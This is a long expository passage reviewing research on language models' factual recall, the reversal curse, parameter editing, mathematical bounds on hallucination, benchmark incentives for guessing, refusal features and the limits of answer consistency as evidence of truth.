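Language models do worse on the long tail, the many facts that few texts mention. For the strongest models, WikiProfile suggests that recalling these facts is a larger problem than storing them in the parameters. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed, a gap of five points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% and 84.6% of the facts it had encoded, a gap of about 21 points.

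All these facts come from Wikipedia, which model developers are likely to include in their training data and which other sites copy. A fact that appears only in a parish newsletter or a company's annual report may well be missing from the model's parameters, and WikiProfile cannot measure how often that happens.

Reversed questions cause a different kind of failure. Berglund and colleagues (2024) showed that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A, a failure they named the reversal curse. A plausible reason is that training on a sentence that begins with Oasis and ends with the Boardwalk makes the model more likely to produce "the Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but does not directly train it to produce "Oasis" after "the Boardwalk". A database stores both names in one row and can search by either.

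The reversal curse persists in recent models, although it is smaller than its name suggests. GPT-5 recalled 74% of encoded facts on reversed questions, about nine percentage points lower than on direct ones. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine.

Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. However, a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk lists Oasis among the options. Once the name is in the prompt, the model can use the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk that it learned in training, and may not need a link in the other direction. The result shows that a model can recognise the answer to a reversed question, but not how its parameters store the fact.

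The same difficulty may explain many of the missing spouses in GPTKB. An article about a famous person often names the spouse, so the model learns to produce the spouse's name after the famous person's. The training data may contain few texts that name the less famous partner first.

### Why thinking helps

Thinking let models built for it recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it. It helped most where recall without thinking was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points on little-known facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from nine points to two. Even with thinking, the strongest models could not recall about 11 to 12% of the facts.

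It is surprising at first that thinking helps, because the facts need no reasoning. A person who cannot remember where Oasis first played will not deduce it. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. The first is that thinking might produce more varied answers, some of which are right by luck, but the models' answers to the same question became more uniformly correct. The second is that thinking might let the model infer the fact from others. The third is that it might generate related text that makes the right answer more probable, much as the Wikipedia passage does in the encoding test. They favour the third, partly because thinking recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test.

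Thinking before answering can also help a model with a reversed question. The model can list several bands that might have played at the Boardwalk and then recall where each one first played, which is the direction in which it learned the fact.

Someone who uses a model for facts should therefore leave thinking on, especially for obscure subjects and reversed questions. Thinking costs more and takes longer, but it was the only way the strongest models in the study could recall 10 to 20% of the facts. However, it does not reliably protect against misleading text in the prompt. When Xu and colleagues had ordinary models reason step by step before answering, the misleading text lowered some models' accuracy more than it did when they answered directly. Asking a model to reconsider its first answer helped in nearly every case.

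### One fact, several stores?

Calderon and colleagues describe a fact as something that a model's parameters either hold or lack. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, argue that a model may hold the same fact separately for different kinds of question rather than in a single store.

In their first experiment, they tested OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions, at 105 points in its training. They used 230 facts from five relations: a country's capital, a country's official language, a landmark's country, the city of a company's headquarters, and a musician's instrument. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

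If all the formats drew on one store, a fact that the model could retrieve in one format should be available in every other format that the model had learned to handle. Suppose the model first answers an open question about France's capital at point 30 and becomes competent at multiple choice in general at point 40. It should then pick Paris in a multiple-choice question by point 40. In general,

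E(fact, format) ≤ max(E(fact, any other format), E(format))

where E is the first point at which the model succeeds. E(format) is the point at which it can handle the format for at least a quarter of the facts.

The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of fact and format that could test it. For a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, it failed for 50.3%. These failure rates depend somewhat on the probability threshold for success, and with the strictest threshold the larger model's rate fell to 33.5%.

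Some of the failures may have a simpler cause than separate stores. Picking Paris from four options takes less knowledge than producing it unaided, so a model could pass a multiple-choice test on a weakly stored fact long before it could answer an open question about it. The results partly fit this explanation. Facts that had appeared in formats where the model produces the answer carried over to most other formats 40 to 90% of the time, compared with 3 to 42% for facts from formats where it only selects or judges one. But many facts that the model could already produce also failed to carry over. Elhelo and colleagues also found that the separate effects of fact difficulty and format difficulty, added together, could not fully explain the results, because particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variation in the final model.

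The second experiment looked for the parameters themselves. For each fact and format, software searched for a small set of the model's components whose removal would impair the model's ability to give that fact in that format, and little else. The researchers then disabled those components by setting their output to zero, and tested the model with wordings the search had not used.

The results for official languages in OLMo-2-7B were typical. Disabling the components for a fact in one format reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by 8% at most. For example, if the components for an open question about France's language were disabled, the model could fail that question and still pick French from a list.

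In a reverse test, the researchers replaced the country's name in the prompt with a placeholder, which removed the information needed to answer. They then restored only the selected components to their state under the original prompt. This recovered at least 69% of the lost accuracy for the targeted combination and little for the others.

The search was designed to find components with separate effects, and it found some, but this doesn't show that the model holds the fact only there. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other components may contribute and that they did not count the copies of a fact. Formats that ask the model to select or judge also overlapped more with the others. The evidence suggests that the model stores facts in a way that is partly specific to the format, but not in a completely separate database for each one.

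It also suggests another reason why reasoning before answering helps, which is that the intermediate text lets the model draw on knowledge it holds for several formats. In Gemma-2-9B, disabling the components for a question's own format reduced accuracy by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. Disabling the components for another format reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned first (11 to 31%) than when it answered directly (up to 8%).

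The experiments tested only simple relations, on small and medium-sized open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The second experiment used only facts that the model already answered well in every format. It is unknown whether the largest models of 2026 store facts in the same way.

### Correcting a fact in the parameters

Researchers have tried to update single facts, such as the name of a country's prime minister, by editing a model's parameters. The ROME method identifies parameters that a fact depends on and changes them so that the model produces the new answer. MEMIT extends this method to many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

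Both editing methods had done well on invented facts. Mousavi and colleagues tested them on real answers that had gone out of date. Their score is 2ab / (a + b), where a is the success rate on the original questions and b is the success rate on rewordings. A method that succeeds on 90% of the original questions but 30% of the rewordings scores 45%, lower than the ordinary average of 60%. They also read the responses and counted those in which the model no longer produced coherent text.

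| Model | Outdated facts | ROME score | Incoherent after ROME | MEMIT score | Incoherent after MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54 | 17% | 4% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-J | 60 | 11% | 89% | 83% | 2% |
| Llama-2 Chat | 48 | 4% | 97% | 77% | 0% |
| Mistral Instruct | 41 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

ROME made its edits one after another, and in three of the four models a few dozen edits ruined most of the responses. MEMIT worked fairly well on two models, although 23% of Llama-2 Chat's responses after editing were hallucinations. Further training on documents containing the new facts did no better, scoring between 5% and 25%. The models are old and have at most about 7 billion parameters, so newer methods and models may do better.

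Even the good scores may overstate how thoroughly an edit replaces a fact. The rewordings changed only how the question described the position or team, not its direction or format. If the way a model stores a fact depends partly on the format, an edit that corrects the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may leave the model still relying on the old name when it judges a true-or-false statement. The old answer may also return when the model reasons before answering, because reasoning uses components that the edit did not change. Elhelo and colleagues raise both possibilities, but they disabled components rather than editing facts, so their experiments do not show how often either would happen.

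Because of the reversal curse, an edit might also work in only one direction. The model might name the new prime minister when asked about the country, but still describe the previous one as prime minister when asked about that person. Anyone who edits a fact would need to test it in both directions, in several formats, and with and without thinking, and check that unrelated facts haven't changed.

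A model that has been taught a new fact can still get it wrong when the prompt contains misleading text. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 100 facts it had previously got wrong. Training on many paraphrases of each question and answer raised its accuracy to 92.4%, but only to 30.9% when misleading text was added to the prompt. When they instead trained the model to keep its answer the same in varied contexts, it scored 93.0% on the plain questions and 60.6% with misleading text added.

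## Why does a model invent a record instead of saying that none exists?

A model may invent a record even when the prompt tells it to answer only if it knows. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, this instruction and asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Three other models each gave a different incorrect title for his dissertation.

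The explanation starts with the base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or decline some questions.

### Facts that the training text does not contain

Some birthdays, such as Albert Einstein's, appear in the training text many times. Others appear once, perhaps in an obituary, and many never appear. The missing mass is the probability that a new true statement, drawn from the same source as the training text, gives a fact absent from that text.

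Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the missing mass from the facts that occur exactly once. If many facts in a sample turned up only once, a larger sample would probably turn up many new ones. The estimate is

singleton rate = facts that occur exactly once / statements in the training text

Suppose the training text has ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two come from the obituaries of two other people. Two of the ten statements give a birthday that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%, and about one in five further statements should give a birthday that is not yet in the text. Ten statements are far too few for a good estimate, but the error shrinks as the text grows.

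In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used this estimate to derive a lower limit on how often a base model makes false statements. They assumed ideal conditions, in which the training text contains no errors and the world does not change. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. One example is that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a particular restaurant last Tuesday.

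The argument depends on calibration. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to generated text by grouping all the statements that a model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of the model's output as it does of real text.

Suppose that half of all real statements about lunches describe lunches that the training text does not mention. A model that only repeated lunches from the text would give the others a total probability of zero instead of one half, so it would be badly calibrated. A calibrated model has to devote at least about half of its output to lunches that the text does not mention. But nothing in the text distinguishes the unmentioned lunches that people ate from the far larger number that they could have eaten but didn't,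 so nearly all of that half goes to false statements.

For facts of this kind, with at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration ranges from 0 (perfect calibration) to 1. With a million posts about lunches, the last term is 0.007, and the term before it is negligible because possible false statements about lunches vastly outnumber true ones. If half of the posts are about a lunch that appears in no other post, a perfectly calibrated model will make false statements at least 49% of the time.

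The limit does not apply to facts that follow a rule, such as sums, and it is weaker for facts that are partly predictable. For example, if someone eats the same lunch every day, a model could learn to predict what they will eat tomorrow.

Writers in the training text also seldom start a statement and then admit ignorance. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No list of names would be true, but one is still a far more likely continuation than an admission of ignorance. The same pattern would explain GPT-3's answers about the first woman on the moon.

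Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about zero to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the bound permits a hallucination rate below the singleton rate.

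The bound also suggests that a model could make fewer false statements if it were less well calibrated. Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. They trained T5-Small, a very small language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. False statements fell by roughly 40%. With two GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased false statements, but repetition at the start reduced them by 8 to 10%.

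These gains came when the models generated text without being asked for a particular fact. When the researchers prompted T5-Small for one, such as a named person's birthday, its accuracy ended up about the same as before the repetition, while continued ordinary training improved it slightly. Database users ask for particular facts, so this method would probably do little for them.

### From judging answers to generating them

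Kalai and Vempala's result covered neither prompts nor answers such as "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues added both, and derived the limit from the more familiar problem of sorting answers into valid and invalid ones. A model that gave only valid answers would in effect be able to tell them from invalid ones, so a model that can't tell them apart will sometimes give invalid answers.

To make this precise, they turn the model into a classifier. Its test consists of questions paired with answers. Half of the answers are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and half are wrong ones picked at random. The classifier accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible wrong answers to a question, and otherwise rejects it. They prove that

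error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The terms are:

- Error rate: the probability that an answer the model generates is wrong.
- Misclassification rate: the share of test items on which the classifier accepts a wrong answer or rejects a valid one.
- V/E: the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of wrong ones. If these numbers differ between questions, V is the largest number of valid answers and E the smallest number of wrong ones.
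- δ: a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to accepted answers and the share of real answers that the classifier accepts.

The inequality follows from the two mistakes the classifier can make. If it accepts a tenth of the wrong answers, each has a probability above 1/E, so the model must generate them more than a tenth of the time. If it rejects a tenth of the valid answers, a calibrated model must put about a tenth of its probability on rejected answers. Valid answers can account for at most V/E of that, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest goes to wrong answers. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the test.

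Birthdays make a convenient example, with one right date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose a model has learned the right date for 80% of the questions and nothing about the other 20%. On the first group it gives the right date nearly all the probability, and the classifier makes no mistakes. On the second it gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all the dates, including the right one. It is then wrong on half of the test items in this group, which is 10% of the whole test. The model puts 80% of its probability on accepted answers, and 80% of real answers are among them, so δ is zero. This gives

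error rate ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.197

The model's true error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or about 0.199, because it will guess a few of the unknown birthdays correctly. In this case the bound is almost exact.

Nobody knows in advance what share of birthdays a model will fail to learn, but the singleton rate again provides an estimate. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18% for a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million birthday statements, but only 8% for one trained on one million. They also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so 20% is close to the best it could do.

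"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a simple argument for why base models tend to be calibrated. If the calibration error δ were not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted answers by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, and training rewards better predictions. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and further training made it less calibrated.

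### Why a guess scores at least as well as an abstention

Further training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it would otherwise guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages declining. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. On average, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points, so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1/365 chance of being right, scores better than abstaining.

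Suppose one model takes a test of 1,000 questions, correctly answers the 600 on which it has high confidence, and abstains on the rest. It scores 60%. Another model has learned the same facts but guesses on the other 400 questions and gets 40 right. It scores 64% and ranks higher, although it made 360 false statements and the first model made none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but judging by its scoring guide, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

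They propose that benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers and state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the break-even confidence is t.

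With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, apparently by mistake, since that would make the confidence threshold two thirds.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. At 75%, both choices average 0. Setting t to zero removes the penalty and restores ordinary grading.

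Some benchmarks already penalize errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialized tests will have little influence while the best-known ones reward guessing. If a test also states its confidence threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough. The developer has to guess how cautious the model should be when the penalty is hidden.

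The rule works only if a model's confidence is accurate. If its confidence is 0.9 on questions it gets right half the time, the model will answer them, since that is above the 0.75 threshold, and lose an average of one point on each.

This part of the argument is about incentives, and no experiment in the paper tests it. It shows that guessing is the best strategy on most benchmarks, but not how much training aimed at those benchmarks increases fabrication. Developers also train models to decline questions, which tends to have the opposite effect.

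### Where the bounds stop

The lower limits apply to calibrated base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that answers questions from a table, uses a calculator for well-formed sums, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text very poorly, so the limits do not apply to it. A model that searches for facts can also avoid these limits, although right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

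The bounds also do not explain all the fabrication that users see. Kalai and Vempala point out that a published paper usually appears in many places, including indexes, its authors' web pages and other papers' references. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and the bounds do not require models to invent them. Yet half of the references that Xu, Qiu and colleagues collected from 13 models matched no real title. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles. Models could also invent references when they fail to recall titles they have stored.

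In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating just by being poorly calibrated. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it assigns to statements outside its training text. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training text is assumed to contain only true statements. They prove that the reverse is also very likely. If there are at most K true statements and U possible statements outside the training text, a model that innovates at all also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/U. Poor calibration therefore does not prevent hallucination unless the model also stops producing new statements.

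They also show how much it must hallucinate. With probability at least 1 − d, for any d between K/U and 1,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(d × U))

Suppose a million possible statements are missing from the training text, 1,000 of them are true, and the model gives the million a total probability of 10%. With d = 0.05, the factor in brackets is 0.98. The model's hallucination rate is then at least 9.8% with a probability of at least 95%, which would mean that nearly everything new it produces is false.

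This result does not depend on the amount of training text. One of Kalai and Vempala's earlier bounds does, and in the same example it gives no guarantee once the text has more than about 1,000 statements, which might suggest that enough data could eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala removed this dependence only by adding an assumption about how likely the unseen facts are. Das and Srivastava do not need that assumption, but their bound in terms of missing mass is weaker by a factor of K + 1. With 1,000 true statements, a missing mass of 20% would guarantee only a hallucination rate of at least about 0.02%, so their bound based on innovation is more informative.

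The paper's argument still assumes that a model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, but real models sometimes can. For example, a model that has learned a county's area and population can work out its population density, even if no text gives the figure. The paper's experiments do not show how much this matters, because they used simple models trained on about 2,350 customer reviews, and the judges decided whether each generated text could be a review, not whether it was true.

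A database query that only selects rows returns nothing that isn't already stored. A language model is useful partly because it can write sentences that nobody has written before, and the same ability lets it invent a record.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Although a base model tends to guess, chat models do decline some questions. Researchers have looked inside them for what makes the difference.

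Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for internal signals that distinguish familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. They took players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many features, few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognizable concept.

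Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. In Gemma 2 2B, the smaller of the two models, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented title *20 Angry Men*.

To test whether these features affect the model's answers, the researchers changed their strength while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question. Removing that feature's influence from the parameters made it refuse much less often. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature. It also declined to answer a question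 about a famous player when they strengthened the unknown-entity feature.

The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. Some of a model's components, called attention heads, fetch facts about an entity from the place in the text where its name appears. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attended less to unknown names, and that strengthening the feature made them attend less to known names too.

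The researchers found these features in the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Later training seems to have connected refusals to a signal that already existed. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers had to strengthen the features a great deal. The features therefore probably account for only part of the behaviour.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests how a model's signal that it knows an answer can fail. It reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, because one group of features is active whenever a user asks a question and promotes the response that there isn't enough information. When the question is about something familiar, such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress that response and the model answers. The model doesn't recognize the name "Michael Batkin",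 so it declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention if the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. Recognizing the name suppresses the refusal, and the model generates a plausible answer. In one case the researchers traced, they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When they suppressed the features for known entities and known answers strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked the same question about a less well-known researcher.

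Familiarity with a person's name is a poor test of whether a model can answer a question about them, because the model may still lack the particular attribute requested. A database avoids this problem because it can hold a record for a person and still return an empty value for one column. If other models work in the same way, they may be more likely to invent an obscure detail about a famous person than an answer about someone absent from their training data. This could also contribute to invented references that name well-known authors.

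But models do not always refuse when a name is unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 made claims about some of the things that Giordano and Razniewski had invented. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. The balance between refusing and answering may also differ in Claude 3.5 Haiku's successors.

### Signals that do not stop the answer

A model may answer even when it has information that should lead it to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that a small Gemma chat model had answered, correctly or not, and found a feature in the model that tended to be stronger before wrong answers. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the feature would be stronger before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

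Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how such information loses out. They examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, just before each model generated the first token of its response. At that point the model has a score for every possible token, from which it computes the probabilities. The researchers calculated

margin = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins an abstention

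A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. For one unanswerable question, the margin in Qwen 3.5 4B was 3.25, meaning the leading answer token was about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token.

Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models partly distinguished the two. Still, an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, and the share for individual models ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

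The researchers then identified the components that affect the margin most, typically about 5% of the total. Those that promote an answer tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote an abstention. By the time the later components act, the lean towards answering is often too strong for them to reverse.

The interventions complicate this account. Multiplying the output of the answer-promoting components by ten almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but multiplying the output of the later, abstention-promoting components, even by 1,000, hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models answered. If the later components were simply too weak, strengthening them that much should have had a larger effect, although such extreme settings may also disrupt the model.

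Two of the three question sets that Nguyen and colleagues used include passages that lack the information needed to answer the questions. The third contains questions that have no definite answer. No set includes requests for a record that could exist but doesn't, such as a paper that a real researcher never wrote, so it is uncertain whether the same components are responsible when a model invents a record.

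## Why can a model's answers agree with one another and still be false?

Agreement between two witnesses who have never spoken is good evidence, because they would probably make different mistakes. A model's answers are rarely independent in this way, so they can share the same mistake. Details within one answer depend on each other, repeated answers come from the same parameters, and different models learn from much of the same text.

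### Details that fit an invented record

A language model generates each token based on the text so far, so details that follow an invention tend to fit it. GPT-3 invented a wife for Alan Turing, "Sara Lavington". If it had gone on to give the year of their wedding, the most probable years would have fallen within Turing's adult life, but that fit would not be evidence that she existed.

Researchers sometimes use this ability to create fictional data on purpose. Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, tested whether language models can turn help-desk requests such as "I need to access our gitlab" into access rules. Real help-desk emails can contain private information, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 generate a university network instead. The model first listed departments with short descriptions, then filled each one with users, devices and services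 in separate calls. The network had 1,007 users, 1,013 devices and 571 services in 50 departments or segments.

The researchers loaded the output into an SQL database to check that it met the necessary constraints on attributes. Such constraints can require, for example, that every device's owner appears in the table of users. A network can pass all these checks even though none of its users or devices exist. The researchers also supplied some of the coherence themselves. GPT-4.1 generated each department without access to the others, so they put unique identifiers and usernames into each prompt to prevent clashes.

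When someone asks a model for real records and loads them into a database, the database's constraints can catch errors such as two birth dates for one person. But they check only that the rows have the right form and do not contradict each other, so invented rows can pass just as true ones do.

In longer answers, one invention can lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in open models' long answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. About 29% of the larger model's claims were unsupported when they followed a supported claim, which implies about 50% when they followed an unsupported one.

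Part of this effect may come from the subject, since a model that knows little about a person will make many false claims about them anyway. The ratio stayed above 1 when Chakrabarti counted only answers that contained both kinds of claim, but this restriction only partly removes the problem. The ratio rose mainly because unsupported claims after a supported one became much rarer, falling from 74% to 29%, so the rise doesn't mean that larger models invent more.

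Chakrabarti also measured the models' uncertainty about the next token. This uncertainty rose at the first unsupported claim and fell back by half within one token. Once a guess is in the text, words that fit it are easy to predict, so the details that follow can have high probabilities whether or not the guess was right.

### The same error in every sample

A user who doubts an answer can ask again in a new conversation. The second answer does not depend on the first, but it comes from the same probabilities. If a model gives a false answer with probability p, the chance that 15 samples all give it is p¹⁵, which is 86% when p is 0.99, 46% when p is 0.95, and about 0.05% when p is 0.6. Repeated sampling therefore measures how likely the model is to give an answer, which can be high even when the answer is false.

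In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same error. When a model's answer at temperature zero was wrong, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. They used software to judge whether two answers had the same meaning, which required each to follow logically from the other.

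The tests covered nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors. The models all date from 2024. At a higher temperature, the samples would vary more, so fewer errors would count as self-consistent.

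Tan and colleagues did not test the cause, but they suggest it is misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Ganesh and colleagues similarly trace errors that persist across different wordings to false or partial knowledge, misconceptions and myths in the training data. This would explain the trend with size. A larger model learns many facts that a smaller one has to guess, but learning the training text more thoroughly does not correct a falsehood repeated in that text.

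Thinking can make a model's remaining errors more uniform. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Each model answered every problem eight times. For problems with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi measured agreement as the share of wrong-answer pairs that matched. If five of the eight answers are wrong and four of those five are the same, six of the ten pairs match, so the agreement is 0.6.

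Thinking raised the average agreement among wrong answers in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without thinking.

These were mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, so the effect on recalling single facts may differ. Thinking also reduced the share of problems on which most answers were wrong, from 37% to 14%. It therefore still helps overall, but with thinking on, agreement among answers may be weaker evidence that they are correct.

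A model's answers can agree very closely and still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate course had collected from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, with 50 answers per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1-mini's answers agreed less often but were slightly more accurate overall, with 52% correct compared with 48% for GPT-4.1.

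Some of this agreement was about an option's position, not its content. When Ding shuffled the answer options in 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. The questions are also unusually hard, and a few may have faulty answer keys, so the 48% error rate does not apply to everyday factual questions.

A model can also check its own answer, agree with it, and still be wrong. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, generate something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then asked each model whether its own output had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. This correlation across ten models is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, though it does not show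 that consistency causes mistakes.

### How much should a stable answer count?

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and 70 of its answers are true. On repeated sampling, 65 of the true answers and 12 of the 30 false ones stay the same. Consistency is then evidence that an answer is true, but 12 of the 77 consistent answers are still false.

| | Stable | Not stable | Total |
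|---|---|---|---|
| True | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| False | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

By Bayes' rule,

P(true | stable) = P(stable | true) × P(true) / P(stable) = (65/70 × 0.70) / 0.77 = 65/77 ≈ 84%

Learning that an answer is stable raises the probability that it is true from 70% to 84%. Learning that it is unstable changes the probability more, lowering it to 22%, because only 5 of the 23 unstable answers are true.

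How often a stable answer is true depends heavily on how much the model knows about the subject. Suppose only 30 of 100 answers about an obscure subject are true, and that true and false answers are stable at the same rates as before. About 28 true answers and 28 false ones will then be stable, so a stable answer is as likely to be false as true.

Whether stability is good evidence of truth also depends on how many of the false answers are stable. Suppose a better model gives 85 true answers, of which 79 are stable, but still repeats the same 12 errors. Tan and colleagues found this pattern as models grew. A stable answer is now true with probability 79/91, or 87%, hardly more than the 85% for all the model's answers. The better model is more reliable, but the stability of an answer adds little information about whether it is true.

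### When different models agree

The same calculation applies when a second model agrees with the first. Its agreement is strong evidence only if it rarely repeats the first model's errors, but developers train many models on the same web pages and books, so those models may share errors.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found an early sign of how much models have in common. In *Shared Imagination*, they had one model invent a concept, in physics or law for example, write a four-option question about it and mark one option as correct. Another model then answered the question. No fact could settle it, so a guess should match the marked option 25% of the time. Across 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families, the answers matched 54% of the time.

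The rate rose to 86% when the first model wrote a paragraph about its concept before writing the question, even though the second model never saw the paragraph. The marked option was often the longest, but this clue was not enough to explain the scores. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models. The experiment shows that the models found the same options plausible, but not that they would invent the same concept if asked separately.

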